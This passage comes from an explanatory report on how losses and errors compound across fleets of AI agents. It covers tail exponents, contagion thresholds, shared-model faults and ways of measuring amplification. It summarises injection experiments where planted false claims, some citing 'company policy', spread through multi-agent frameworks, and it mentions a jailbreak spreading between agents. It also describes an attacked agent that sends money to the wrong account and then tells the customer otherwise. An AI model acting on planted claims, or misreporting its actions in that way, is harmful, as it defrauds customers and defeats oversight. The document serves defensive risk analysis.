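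Here θ is the smallest loss that counts, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The lower α is, the heavier the tail. Chen and Wang give the rule that the average of Xⁿ is infinite if α is n or less, so the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. The table applies this to a smallest loss of $10,000.

| Exponent α | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | Average loss | Variance |
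|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $15,000 | Finite |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | Infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 1 in 25 | Infinite | Infinite |

An exponent of 1 works like the coin game. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so losses between $100,000 and $1 million add as much to the average as losses between $10,000 and $100,000, and so does the next range up. With an exponent below 1, each range adds more than the one before. An operator can still calculate the average of its past losses, but that average won't stabilize as data accumulate, because eventually a new loss outweighs all the earlier ones.

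If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the sample average still converges to the mean, but slowly, and the usual formula for its margin of error doesn't apply.

Exponents below 1 appear in real data. Chen and Wang report studies that found exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. Another study found exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business for operational losses at banks, such as fraud and failed systems. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two were clearly below 1 given the uncertainty.

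Nobody has enough data to estimate the exponent for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest possible loss per incident is rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control extreme risks. This is a forecast of a trend, based mostly on lawsuits and public incident reports.

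Heavy tails also change how losses from several agents add up. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) explains that when losses have an infinite mean, spreading money over independent assets increases extreme risk rather than reducing it. Similarly, if ten agents share no fault and have independent losses with a tail exponent of 0.7, the system's extreme losses, such as the loss exceeded once in 100,000 cases, are about 27 times those of one agent, not ten times. The paper adds that such extreme models may not be relevant in practice.

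### Isn't every real loss finite?

One objection to an infinite mean is that no real system can lose an infinite amount. Chen and Wang accept that the world's money is finite. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes the same point about pandemic deaths, which appear to have an infinite mean even though no disease can kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo note that any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean and variance, so an infinite mean can only be a feature of the model.

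The objection is correct but of limited help. A cap on losses makes the average finite, but the average then depends almost entirely on the cap. With the same exponent of 0.7 and smallest loss of $10,000, the average loss is $109,000 with a cap of $1 million, about $1 million with a cap of $1 billion, and $8.3 million with a cap of $1 trillion. Half of all losses are below about $27,000 in all three cases.

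Past losses are unlikely to reveal where the cap is. In 97% of samples of 100 losses, no loss would reach $1 billion, so the operator couldn't tell a cap of $1 billion from one of $1 trillion, although the average loss would be eight times as large with the higher cap. Taleb and Cirillo describe this situation, in which losses look unlimited because the cap is so remote. Their method estimates a finite average, but it needs the cap as an input. It stretches the scale mathematically so that the cap moves to infinity, estimates the tail there, and converts the result back.

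Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several organisations, along with four catastrophes of at least $1 billion. They found that an event ten times as large is five to seven times less likely, and that one costing $100 billion to $250 billion should occur about once every 206 years. They consider such an event catastrophic but within the range that insurers handle in other fields.

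The estimate is encouraging for insurers, but it extrapolates to an event 100 times as large as any in the five years of data. It also uses the number of victims to stand in for the money lost. And an estimate of how often a $250 billion loss occurs doesn't rule out a larger one.

For a single company, Taleb and Cirillo suggest a much lower cap, since a firm can't lose more than it is worth. That cap applies to the owners' losses, but customers whose savings or medical records an agent has exposed can lose far more than the company could pay them. If the assessor counts customers' losses too, the cap may be as large as the value of everything the agents can reach. A retailer that knows only that its losses fall below some enormous cap still can't decide how much cash to hold or whether to switch the agents on.

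## When does an error spread from agent to agent?

The refund agents can read the policy document but cannot write to it. If they could, one agent's mistake could mislead others, which could then pass it on. Some such errors die out after a few agents, while others reach most of the fleet. The outcome depends mainly on the branching ratio, R, which is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects.

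### Below and at a ratio of 1

An error starts with one agent. That agent passes it to R others on average, they pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

This comes to 2 agents at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If each affected agent costs $500 to put right, the average loss rises from $1,000 to $5,000 to $50,000. (The formula assumes a fleet so large that an error rarely reaches the same agent twice.)

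When R is close to 1, a small mistake in measuring it greatly changes the estimate of how many agents an error will affect. An operator that estimates R at 0.95, give or take 0.04, can only conclude that the average error affects between 11 and 100 agents. Even for that precision, the operator would have to trace how many agents each of about 2,300 affected agents passed the error to.

Most errors reach far fewer agents than the average. At R = 0.99, if the number of agents that each affected agent passes the error to follows a Poisson distribution, 37% of errors stop at the first agent. A few very large cascades raise the average to 100 agents.

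At R = 1 the sum has no limit. The chance that a cascade exceeds n agents is then about 0.8/√n, so about 1 in 12 cascades exceeds 100 agents and 1 in 125 exceeds 10,000. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, so the average cascade size is infinite. Each agent still costs only $500, so the heavy tail comes entirely from how the error spreads. In a real fleet, the number of agents limits the size of a cascade. Nagaraj and Lee note that at R = 1 the largest outbreak grows with the fleet, but more slowly.

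### Above a ratio of 1

If R is above 1, an error can reach a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that share for agents with random links. If each agent has c links on average, and an error crosses each link with probability q, then R = c × q. For example, if agents have an average of ten links and the probability is 0.2, then R = 2.

Suppose an outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet. On average, R × S affected agents pass the error to any given agent, and the chance that none of them does is e^(−RS). The agents that escape are the ones to which nobody passes the error, so

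1 − S = e^(−RS).

With random links, S is also the probability that an error at a randomly chosen agent spreads widely instead of dying out after reaching a few agents. The table shows this for 10,000 agents.

| R | Chance that one error takes off | Agents it then reaches | Average over all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 1,800 | 310 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 3,100 | 980 |
| 1.6 | 64% | 6,400 | 4,100 |
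| 2 | 80% | 8,000 | 6,300 |

Just above the threshold, the average number of agents an error reaches understates how severe an outbreak can be. At R = 1.1, an outbreak reaches nearly six times as many agents as the average error does.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of 4,000 agents. Above the threshold, the outbreaks differed from the formula's predictions by half a percentage point on average. This confirms the mathematics, but it isn't evidence about real agents, because the simulated ones follow the model's rules. Nagaraj and Lee expect other patterns of links to have a threshold too, though not in exactly the same place.

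### Dividing the fleet into segments

Splitting the fleet into segments that cannot affect each other can limit an outbreak, because an error stays in the segment where it starts. Nagaraj and Lee find that, with R = 2, the worst outbreak falls from 80% of the fleet to 40% with two segments, 20% with four, 10% with eight and 5% with 16.

Those figures are based on R staying at 2 inside each segment, as it would if agents replaced their lost links with new ones nearby. If the operator cut the links between two halves of the fleet and agents didn't replace them, each agent would lose half its links and R would fall to 1. An outbreak could then not reach a fixed share of the fleet, so the 40% is a cautious estimate in this respect.

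In another respect it is optimistic, because the limit holds only when the error starts at a single point. An attacker who plants the same error in all 16 segments brings the figure back to the full 80%.

Operators may also overlook some of the links. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared passwords and tools, from messages in which one agent persuades another to act. Suppose the technical links give a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4. The total is 1.2, so an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, but an operator who checks only the technical links will conclude that outbreaks will stay small. If persuasion alone has a ratio of 1.6, an outbreak can reach at least 64% of the fleet, no matter how many segments the operator divides the technical links into.

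The two ratios should be added only if an agent that has been persuaded to take a harmful action can spread the problem by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasion, only the larger ratio matters, and the fleet with 0.8 and 0.4 is safe from large outbreaks. Nagaraj and Lee think adding them is usually right when agents share a workspace, since the harmful action is often to write something that others will read. This is plausible, but they have no measurements to support it.

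Cutting links between agents also blocks useful information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites studies of communication patterns in which moderately sparse links worked best, because they held back errors while letting useful results through.

### A model for small teams

Most teams of agents are small, and their designers choose who reads whom. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads through such a team. An agent adopts the claim if its output implies the claim or relies on it. The model has three ingredients:

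- β, the adoption probability, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round after reading one agent that already has.
- δ, the correction rate, is the share of adopters that drop the claim in each round.
- A, the adjacency matrix, is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere.

If s_i is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, its value in the next round is

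(1 − δ) s_i + (1 − s_i) × [1 − Π(1 − β s_j)],

where the product Π runs over every agent j that i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim. The second covers agents that don't have it yet and adopt it from at least one of the agents they read.

While the claim is still rare, the formula is almost linear, and the spectral radius ρ(A), the size of the largest eigenvalue of A, summarises the network in one number. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with their length. In a full mesh of five agents, each agent reads the four others, so ρ(A) = 4. In a star, where four workers read each other only through a hub, ρ(A) = 2.

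In every round, the claim's presence is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ(A), so it grows if

βρ(A) > δ.

The condition comes from the study of epidemics. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) explains that researchers in that field relate an infection's spread through a network to a spectral radius in the same way.

For a full mesh of five agents, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, βρ(A) is 1.48, which is 59 times δ, and the growth factor is 2.455. If one agent starts with the claim, the full formula predicts that coverage, the average share of agents that have adopted it, rises from 20% to 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three.

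The ratio of 59 corresponds to the branching ratio, since an adopter keeps the claim for 40 rounds on average and passes it to 1.48 others in each. But the team has only four other agents, and the trials lasted five rounds. So the condition correctly indicates fast growth at the start, although 59 cannot be used to forecast how many agents will adopt the claim.

The fitted correction rate, δ, is also doubtful as evidence of how often agents correct real errors. To fit the model, Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials for each pattern of links and counted how many agents repeated a random codeword. The codeword had no meaning, so no agent could find it false and correct it. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real attacks instead, predicted and observed coverage typically differed by about 17 percentage points.

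### Six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested teams of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks. They added an outdated notice about a change of data source to the standing instructions of the agent that received the team's work first.

| Framework | Pattern of links | Agents that ended with the error |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
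| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Full mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Full mesh | 100% |

Several of these teams had a reviewer or quality checker, but that didn't stop the error. This is worrying, but agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, and a reviewer with no independent record of the data source had little reason to object. The experiment shows how far an error spreads once the first agent fully trusts it.

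In a separate set of attacks, Xie and colleagues inserted a single false message instead. The agents analysed income data, solved competition-style mathematics problems with a calculator, or answered school science questions with the help of Wikipedia. Each combination of framework, task and attack had 60 runs. (The paper doesn't name the language model behind the agents.)

A plainly worded false claim corrupted the final result in at most 12% of runs in most combinations of framework and task, but in 46.7% of runs for MetaGPT on the mathematics problems. When the same kind of claim came with a phrase such as "per company policy", it corrupted the result in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it did so in 32% to 52%.

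The pattern of links was the same for both wordings, so A and ρ(A) cannot explain the difference. In the model, the wording changes β. CrewAI and LangGraph also differ greatly although both connect their agents in a star, probably because they route and reuse messages differently. An operator therefore can't tell from a system's diagram alone whether an error will spread through it.

Other evidence suggests that agents can be quite resistant to one another's influence. Nagaraj and Lee report an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models took a classic herding test previously given to financial professionals. The models followed their own private information in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often where doing so was profitable. The adoption probability therefore depends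 on the operator's instructions as well as the model.

### Growth that happens only once

The threshold does not fit the results from the two chains. Xie and colleagues build the matrix for a chain from forward links only, so each agent reads only the one before it. The spectral radius of this matrix is zero, so the condition βρ(A) > δ fails for any positive correction rate δ, however high β is. Yet coverage along the chain reached 92% in the codeword trials, and the outdated notice reached 89.2% of agents in the LangChain pipeline.

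The condition describes self-sustaining growth, which requires a loop. In a chain, an error stops spreading when it reaches the last agent, so the number of affected agents grows only once, from one to at most the length of the chain. In the model, the claim then fades very slowly. At the correction rate fitted to the LangChain attacks, 0.002 per round, half of the adopters would still hold the claim after about 350 rounds, but the pipeline runs only once.

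Ranking systems by the threshold can be misleading, because an error can reach more agents in a system below it than in one above it. Suppose an orchestrator instructs ten agents, each of those instructs ten more, and none report back. Errors can only pass down once, so the spectral radius is zero and the system is below the threshold, but one error at the top can reach all 111 agents. Two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of 1, which puts them above the threshold when β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, but an error can affect at most those two agents.

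In a one-way workflow, an assessor can find the maximum number of agents an error could affect by counting those downstream of it. To estimate how strongly the error affects them, Yu and colleagues add up its effects along paths no longer than the longest path taken in a run. They represent each call to an agent separately, so an agent that runs three times appears three times, and a loop becomes a chain of finite length.

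A threshold matters more when agents keep interacting. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility* cites Agent Smith, an experiment in which a jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules) spread among agents that interacted in random pairs, so an affected agent could keep being paired with new agents.

How researchers build the matrix can also put every system above the threshold. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how agents adopt one another's preferences, sets each agent's influence on itself to 1. In a fully connected team, any positive influence between agents then makes the spectral radius greater than 1. Two agents that influence each other by only 0.01 have a spectral radius of 1.01, which would count as amplification. The paper acknowledges this and suggests subtracting the self-influence to get a more conventional threshold. The model by Xie and colleagues has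 a similar weakness when the fitted correction rate is zero, because any loop with a positive β then meets the condition.

So there is good reason to expect a threshold in large systems with loops, but little evidence of where it is. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reviews experiments on error propagation and finds that none identifies a threshold. To test for one directly, researchers could lower β step by step in a large team, keeping everything else fixed, and check whether errors start to die out at the value the formula predicts.

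### Where the error starts and when someone corrects it

Xie and colleagues also compared errors that began at the hub (the manager or supervisor) with errors that began at a worker in the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error from the hub reached 100% of agents in both, while an error from a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The hub's error therefore reached six to ten times as many agents, though errors aren't necessarily more likely at the hub than at a worker.

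Every worker reads the hub's output, so an error by the hub can mislead the whole team. A worker's error reaches the others only if the hub accepts it and passes it on, so the hub can also protect them by rejecting it.

The model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. With the values fitted to an undefended LangGraph team of four (β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08), an error that starts at a worker would reach 46% of the team after two rounds. The model uses the same β for every link, so it can't describe a team whose supervisor rejects most of the workers' claims while the workers accept all of the supervisor's. A better model would need a separate β for each direction.

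Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. However, this measure counts the wrong material that accumulated before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly. The results show that later corrections leave more work to fix. Finding out whether they are also less likely to succeed would require measuring how often the error survived.

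### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that checks the messages between agents without changing how the agents are linked. A program between the agents splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that match the record and sends those that contradict the record back to the agent that made them. The fastest mode adds a warning label to the remaining claims, the strictest mode checks them all against outside evidence, and a balanced mode checks only those from influential agents such as the hub.

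On average, the three modes kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% for teams whose agents only reviewed their own messages. These averages include the plainly worded attacks, which mostly fail even without a defence, and results varied widely between settings. When the false claim cited company policy or something similar, the fastest mode protected only 20% of LangGraph's data-analysis runs. The strictest mode used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per safely completed task as the fastest one.

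A defence against errors is useful only if the agents can still finish their task. AGrail, an existing guard that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, prevented a corrupted result in about 79% of runs, but the agents safely completed the task in only 11%. With the new defence in its strictest mode, they did so in about 93%. Detecting false claims without blocking them did little to contain their spread.

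The defended teams are still above the threshold by the model's criterion. In the AutoGen team, the defence lowered β from 0.26 to 0.05, but the fitted δ also fell, from 0.10 to zero. The remaining growth factor is 1.15 per round, so an error held by a few agents would spread to roughly four times as many in ten rounds. Final coverage was 8% to 17%, compared with 76% without the defence, which suggests that the defence slowed the error enough for the run to end before it spread widely. Alternatively, δ may have been impossible to estimate because so few agents adopted the claim. Longer runs could show which explanation is correct.

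### From adopted claims to losses

These experiments all count the agents that adopt a claim or the results that contain it, but neither is a harm in itself. If four agents accept an outdated notice about a data source, the consequence may be a failed download, or a wrong analysis that somebody uses to make a large investment. The size of the loss depends on what the affected agents are allowed to do.

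For example, suppose 100 agents in a fleet of 10,000 can make payments, and each one that adopts a false bank account sends $5,000 to a fraudster before staff notice. With R = 2, an outbreak spreads to 80% of the agents it can reach. The table compares three ways to arrange the fleet when one error starts at a random agent. It excludes errors that die out before spreading widely.

| Arrangement | Largest typical loss | Average loss per error |
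|---|---|---|
| One undivided fleet | $400,000 | $320,000 |
| 16 segments, all payment agents in one | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| 16 segments, payment agents spread evenly | $25,000 | $20,000 |

With all the payment agents in one segment, the largest outbreak shrinks from 80% of the fleet to 5%, and the average loss falls by a factor of 16. But if the error starts in the payment segment, the company still loses $400,000. Spreading the payment agents evenly across segments leaves the average loss the same but cuts the severity to $25,000. Companies are likely to divide their agents by department, which would put the payment agents together.

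## What if many agents share the same fault?

Dividing a fleet into 16 segments confines an error to the segment where it starts, but it doesn't contain a fault in a model that all 16 segments use. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share something faulty. For AI agents, the shared part could be a model, a standing prompt, a document, a tool or a supplier. One wrong line in their policy document causes all 200 refund agents to make the same mistake, even though they never exchange messages.

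### Failing together without contact

Nagaraj and Lee describe a hypothetical hospital system in which many triage assistants use one clinical model. The assistants hardly affect one another, so cutting the links between them would do little to limit harm. But an update that made the model worse at judging urgency would affect every assistant's patients at once. A new pattern of symptoms among patients could do the same, even if the model had not changed.

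A shared model causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers its fault in many agents at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model that errs in 1% of cases each handle one of 1,000 unrelated cases. About ten copies will err, more or less independently. If an attacker sends all 1,000 copies the same message, one that exploits a flaw in the model, most could fail together.

You can't tell from total losses whether a fault was shared or spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee point out that both make a fleet's losses rise and fall together, and suggest changing which agents can contact each other to see what difference it makes. If traces show that an agent failed without receiving anything from an affected agent, a shared fault is the more likely explanation.

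### The arithmetic of 1,000 agents

Suppose each of 1,000 agents handles one task per round and fails 1% of the time. On average, ten agents fail in each round, whether or not their failures are related. What changes is how far a single round can depart from that average. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two agents, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For n agents with failure probability p, the standard deviation of the share that fails is

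√( p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ] ).

If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points, or about three agents. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 4.46 points, or about 45 agents. Adding agents shrinks the 1/n terms but doesn't change ρ, so the standard deviation can never fall below √(p(1 − p)ρ), which is 4.45 points here.

| Number of agents | Standard deviation, independent failures | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.2 |
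|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15 points | 5.26 points |
| 100 | 0.99 points | 4.54 points |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | 4.46 points |
| 10,000 | 0.10 points | 4.45 points |

Statisticians also express this as an effective number of independent agents, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation ρ of 0.2, the share of 1,000 agents that fail varies about as much as it would for five independent agents. Adding more agents can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is five in this case.

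Correlation also weakens backups. If one agent checks another and they fail independently, both fail on one task in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.2, both fail on about one in 480.

The correlation between agents' failures doesn't determine how severe the worst round is. In one fleet, about 208 of the 1,000 agents might fail in one round out of 21, and none in the others. In another, all 1,000 might fail in one round out of 500, and about eight in each of the others. Both fleets average ten failures a round and have a correlation of 0.2, but the second fleet's worst round is nearly five times as bad. To estimate severity, an assessor has to find out how many agents depend on the same component.

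### A floor under the fleet's losses

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases. In their model, each agent has a loss of its own in every episode, with mean μ. With probability p, a shared fault also occurs and costs every agent a further amount M. As the fleet grows, the individual losses average out, and the expected shortfall per agent at level τ approaches

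M × p / (1 − τ) + μ.

In the paper's example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and τ is 95%. The formula then gives 0.75, about four times the expected loss of 0.18. The worst 5% of episodes consist of the 3% with the fault, where the loss per agent is 1.15, and another 2% where it is 0.15. The average loss over that 5% is 0.75. A simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared fault, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

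These losses are per agent, so the total loss still grows with the number of agents. As with any expected shortfall over episodes, a rarer fault lowers the floor but does not reduce the harm when it occurs.

The proof assumes that individual losses are independent and have a finite variance, which excludes the heaviest tails discussed earlier. It also assumes that the fault causes the same average loss per agent in a fleet of any size, and occurs in at most a fraction 1 − τ of episodes. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, because averaging can't remove a loss that all agents have at the same time. Measuring M and p for a real fleet is harder, and nobody has done it.

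Another simulation in the monograph estimates the effect in dollars, again with assumed parameters. A single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 agents, each needs only $153 if they fail independently, but $782 if they share a model. The whole fleet therefore needs about $200,000 instead of $39,000. Even with a shared model, each agent needs only about a third of the reserve that a single agent does, because the independent part of the losses still averages out. This contradicts Nagaraj and Lee's statement that such a fleet gets essentially no benefit from diversification.

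### Agents that follow one another

Agents can also fail together because they imitate one another, for example by escalating a dispute when others escalate. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to each agent's own loss. This multiplies the fleet's average loss and its floor by 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.6, the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875. If there is no shared fault and λ is constant, imitation raises a large fleet's average loss, but its losses remain predictable.

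That changes if agents follow one another more closely under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model, and λ is 0.1 in normal conditions but 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressful. The average loss per agent is 0.167 in normal episodes and 0.375 in stressful ones. The expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with an expected loss of 0.173. Adding agents doesn't eliminate this difference.

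Using different models can't close the gap either, since the agents already share nothing except their circumstances. Dividing the agents into groups whose members interact only with each other narrows the gap, but slowly. About a fifth of it remains with 16 groups, and about a tenth with 64. This works only if the groups face stress at different times, which they wouldn't in a market-wide panic.

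Nobody has tested whether agents follow one another more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They propose repeating Hansen and Lee's herding experiment with less time for each decision or with conflicting information.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Hacker and colleagues warn that using models from several developers may not be enough for a company to avoid common-cause failure, because models with similar training data or designs could fail at the same time. They distinguish this from the failure of one widely used model.

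*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

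Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even two models with nothing in common would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at once, which matters more for a fleet.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI judges are correlated. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But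 the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

Wrong labels could explain some of the difference between small and leading models. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three perfect judges would all appear to fail on the same 4% of questions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the ten small-model judges, but such errors would have a larger effect on judges that make few real mistakes.

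Other studies find strong correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, every good forecaster looks wrong.

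Each of these studies gave all its models the same questions, while agents in a fleet usually work on different cases. The correlations therefore suggest what could happen if many agents faced the same attack or unusual situation. They don't show how often agents fail together in ordinary use, and none of the studies measured harmful actions.

### One good model or several?

Using several models has drawbacks. A company that relies on one model can spend its whole testing budget on that model, and one repair fixes every agent. If it uses several, some of its agents will probably run on models that are worse than the best one.

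The hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues partly supports this argument. Simulated firms used language models to rank real résumés, and the researchers checked whether the firms hired the applicants whom people had rated highest. Firms did better with the latest model from each of five developers than with a random mix of models, even though the latest models' errors were more strongly correlated. But the firms did worst when they all used one model. That model was chosen at random, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if they all used the best one.

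Voting among models gives mixed results too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Weak models could also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

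Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on general questions (the RewardBench dataset) and on questions about safety (PKU-SafeRLHF).

| Panel of judges | Error correlation, general | Effective number of judges, general | Majority correct, general | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
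| Those three plus three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three-model panel did best on general questions, where the leading models were far more accurate than the small ones, while the panel of all 11 did best on safety questions, where the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy. The differences between the two panels are small, about seven questions out of 400 and ten out of 300, but they suggest that diversity helps most when the added models are about as good as the ones already in use.

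For a fleet, the choice also depends on how much worse it is to lose all the agents at once than to lose some of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and $600,000 in reserve, and a fault costs $1,000 for each agent it affects. The company can run all the agents on one well-tested model with a 1% chance of a fault each year, or divide them equally among four less-tested models, each with a 2% chance.

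| | One model | Four models, independent faults | Four models, a tenth of faults shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss from a typical fault | $1 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of losing more than the reserve in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Largest possible loss from one fault per model | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

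Using four models instead of one doubles the expected loss but makes the company much less likely to run out of money. If the company had $2 million in reserve, it would do better with one model. If only a tenth of each model's faults also affect the other three, the chance of running out of money is 64 times what the company would calculate by assuming the faults are independent. Using four models also doesn't lower the largest possible loss, because all four can still fail in the same year.

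Slower repairs can cancel the benefit of splitting the fleet. If harm accumulates by the hour, a fault that affects 1,000 agents for one hour does as much damage as one that affects 250 agents for four hours. Splitting the fleet four ways therefore doesn't reduce the damage from a typical fault if each repair takes four times as long.

An update sent to every agent at once can repair them all quickly, but a faulty update can break them all just as quickly, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. An operator can reduce this danger without a second model by installing each update on 10% of the agents first. In a fleet of 1,000, a fault that staff notice at that stage affects only 100 agents. Nagaraj and Lee count such staged updates among the measures that lower the floor. Staging doesn't help against a flaw that every copy already has. Attackers have good reason to look for such a flaw, because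 an exploit that works on the whole fleet brings a larger reward with each additional agent but takes no more effort.

A company that wants several models should choose them by comparing their measured errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from the Gemma family and a large model from the Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model to check the first one's work helped most when their errors differed most. The experiment covered only six arrangements, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

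Using different models also doesn't help when the shared fault is outside the models. If the 200 refund agents ran on four models, they would all still read the same wrong line in the policy document and could still pay out $600,000 an hour. Giving half of them a second copy of the document would halve that loss only if the employee's mistake was in just one copy.

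## How is amplification measured in experiments?

Researchers can measure how strongly a system magnifies errors by planting an error and calculating an amplification factor, which is the error's effect on the whole system divided by its effect where it entered. The factors in two studies from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1 to 17, but they measure different things, and none of them measures a loss in dollars.

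### Two runs of the same request

The simulated finance system that Rahman and colleagues built has seven specialist agents, which handle policy, risk, fraud, compliance, financial analysis, portfolios and customer service. A router calls them in turn, and a decision gate approves or rejects the request. Their method is called HARP, short for Harm Amplification through Role Perturbation, and it has five steps:

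1. Reset the database of customers and accounts, then run a request without an attack.
2. Reset the database to the same state, then run the same request with the attack switched on.
3. Score how far each agent's output in the attacked run deviates from its output in the clean run.
4. Add up the scores of the attacked agents, and separately the scores of all agents that took part.
5. Divide the total for all agents by the total for the attacked agents.

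The resets matter because a transfer in one run would otherwise change the balances that agents see in the next.

Each agent's deviation score is the average of three scores, one from fixed rules and two from AI models. The rules compare the agent's output in the clean and attacked runs on five components: the numbers, the wording, the named entities, the agent's stance (approve or reject) and whether it blocked the request. Suppose a risk agent reports the numbers 40 and 650 in the clean run, and 5 and 650 in the attacked run. Only one of the three distinct numbers appears in both, so the numeric deviation is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Suppose also that the wording deviates by 0.3, the agent's stance changes from reject to approve, which scores 1, and nothing else changes. The rule-based score is then 0.39 if the five components are weighted equally.

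Rahman and colleagues call the two totals local harm and global harm. Both measure how much the outputs changed, whether or not anyone lost anything, so "local deviation" and "global deviation" are more accurate names. A separate impact score, from 0 to 1, measures damage using criteria such as whether the money went to the right account and whether the gate's decision fitted the evidence. The amount of money isn't one of the criteria, so a misdirected $4,000 can score the same as a misdirected $4 million.

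One of their traces shows why they record the whole run. A customer asks to send $3,875 from account A041 to account A049. The risk agent reports a low risk although the customer's record says medium, and the compliance agent changes the expiry date of an identity check. The customer-service agent then sends the money to account A102 but confirms to the customer that it went to A049, so only the record of the tool call reveals the theft. In the undefended runs, an estimated 94% to 98% of the manipulations could not be seen in the final answer.

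### Four attacks and their rankings

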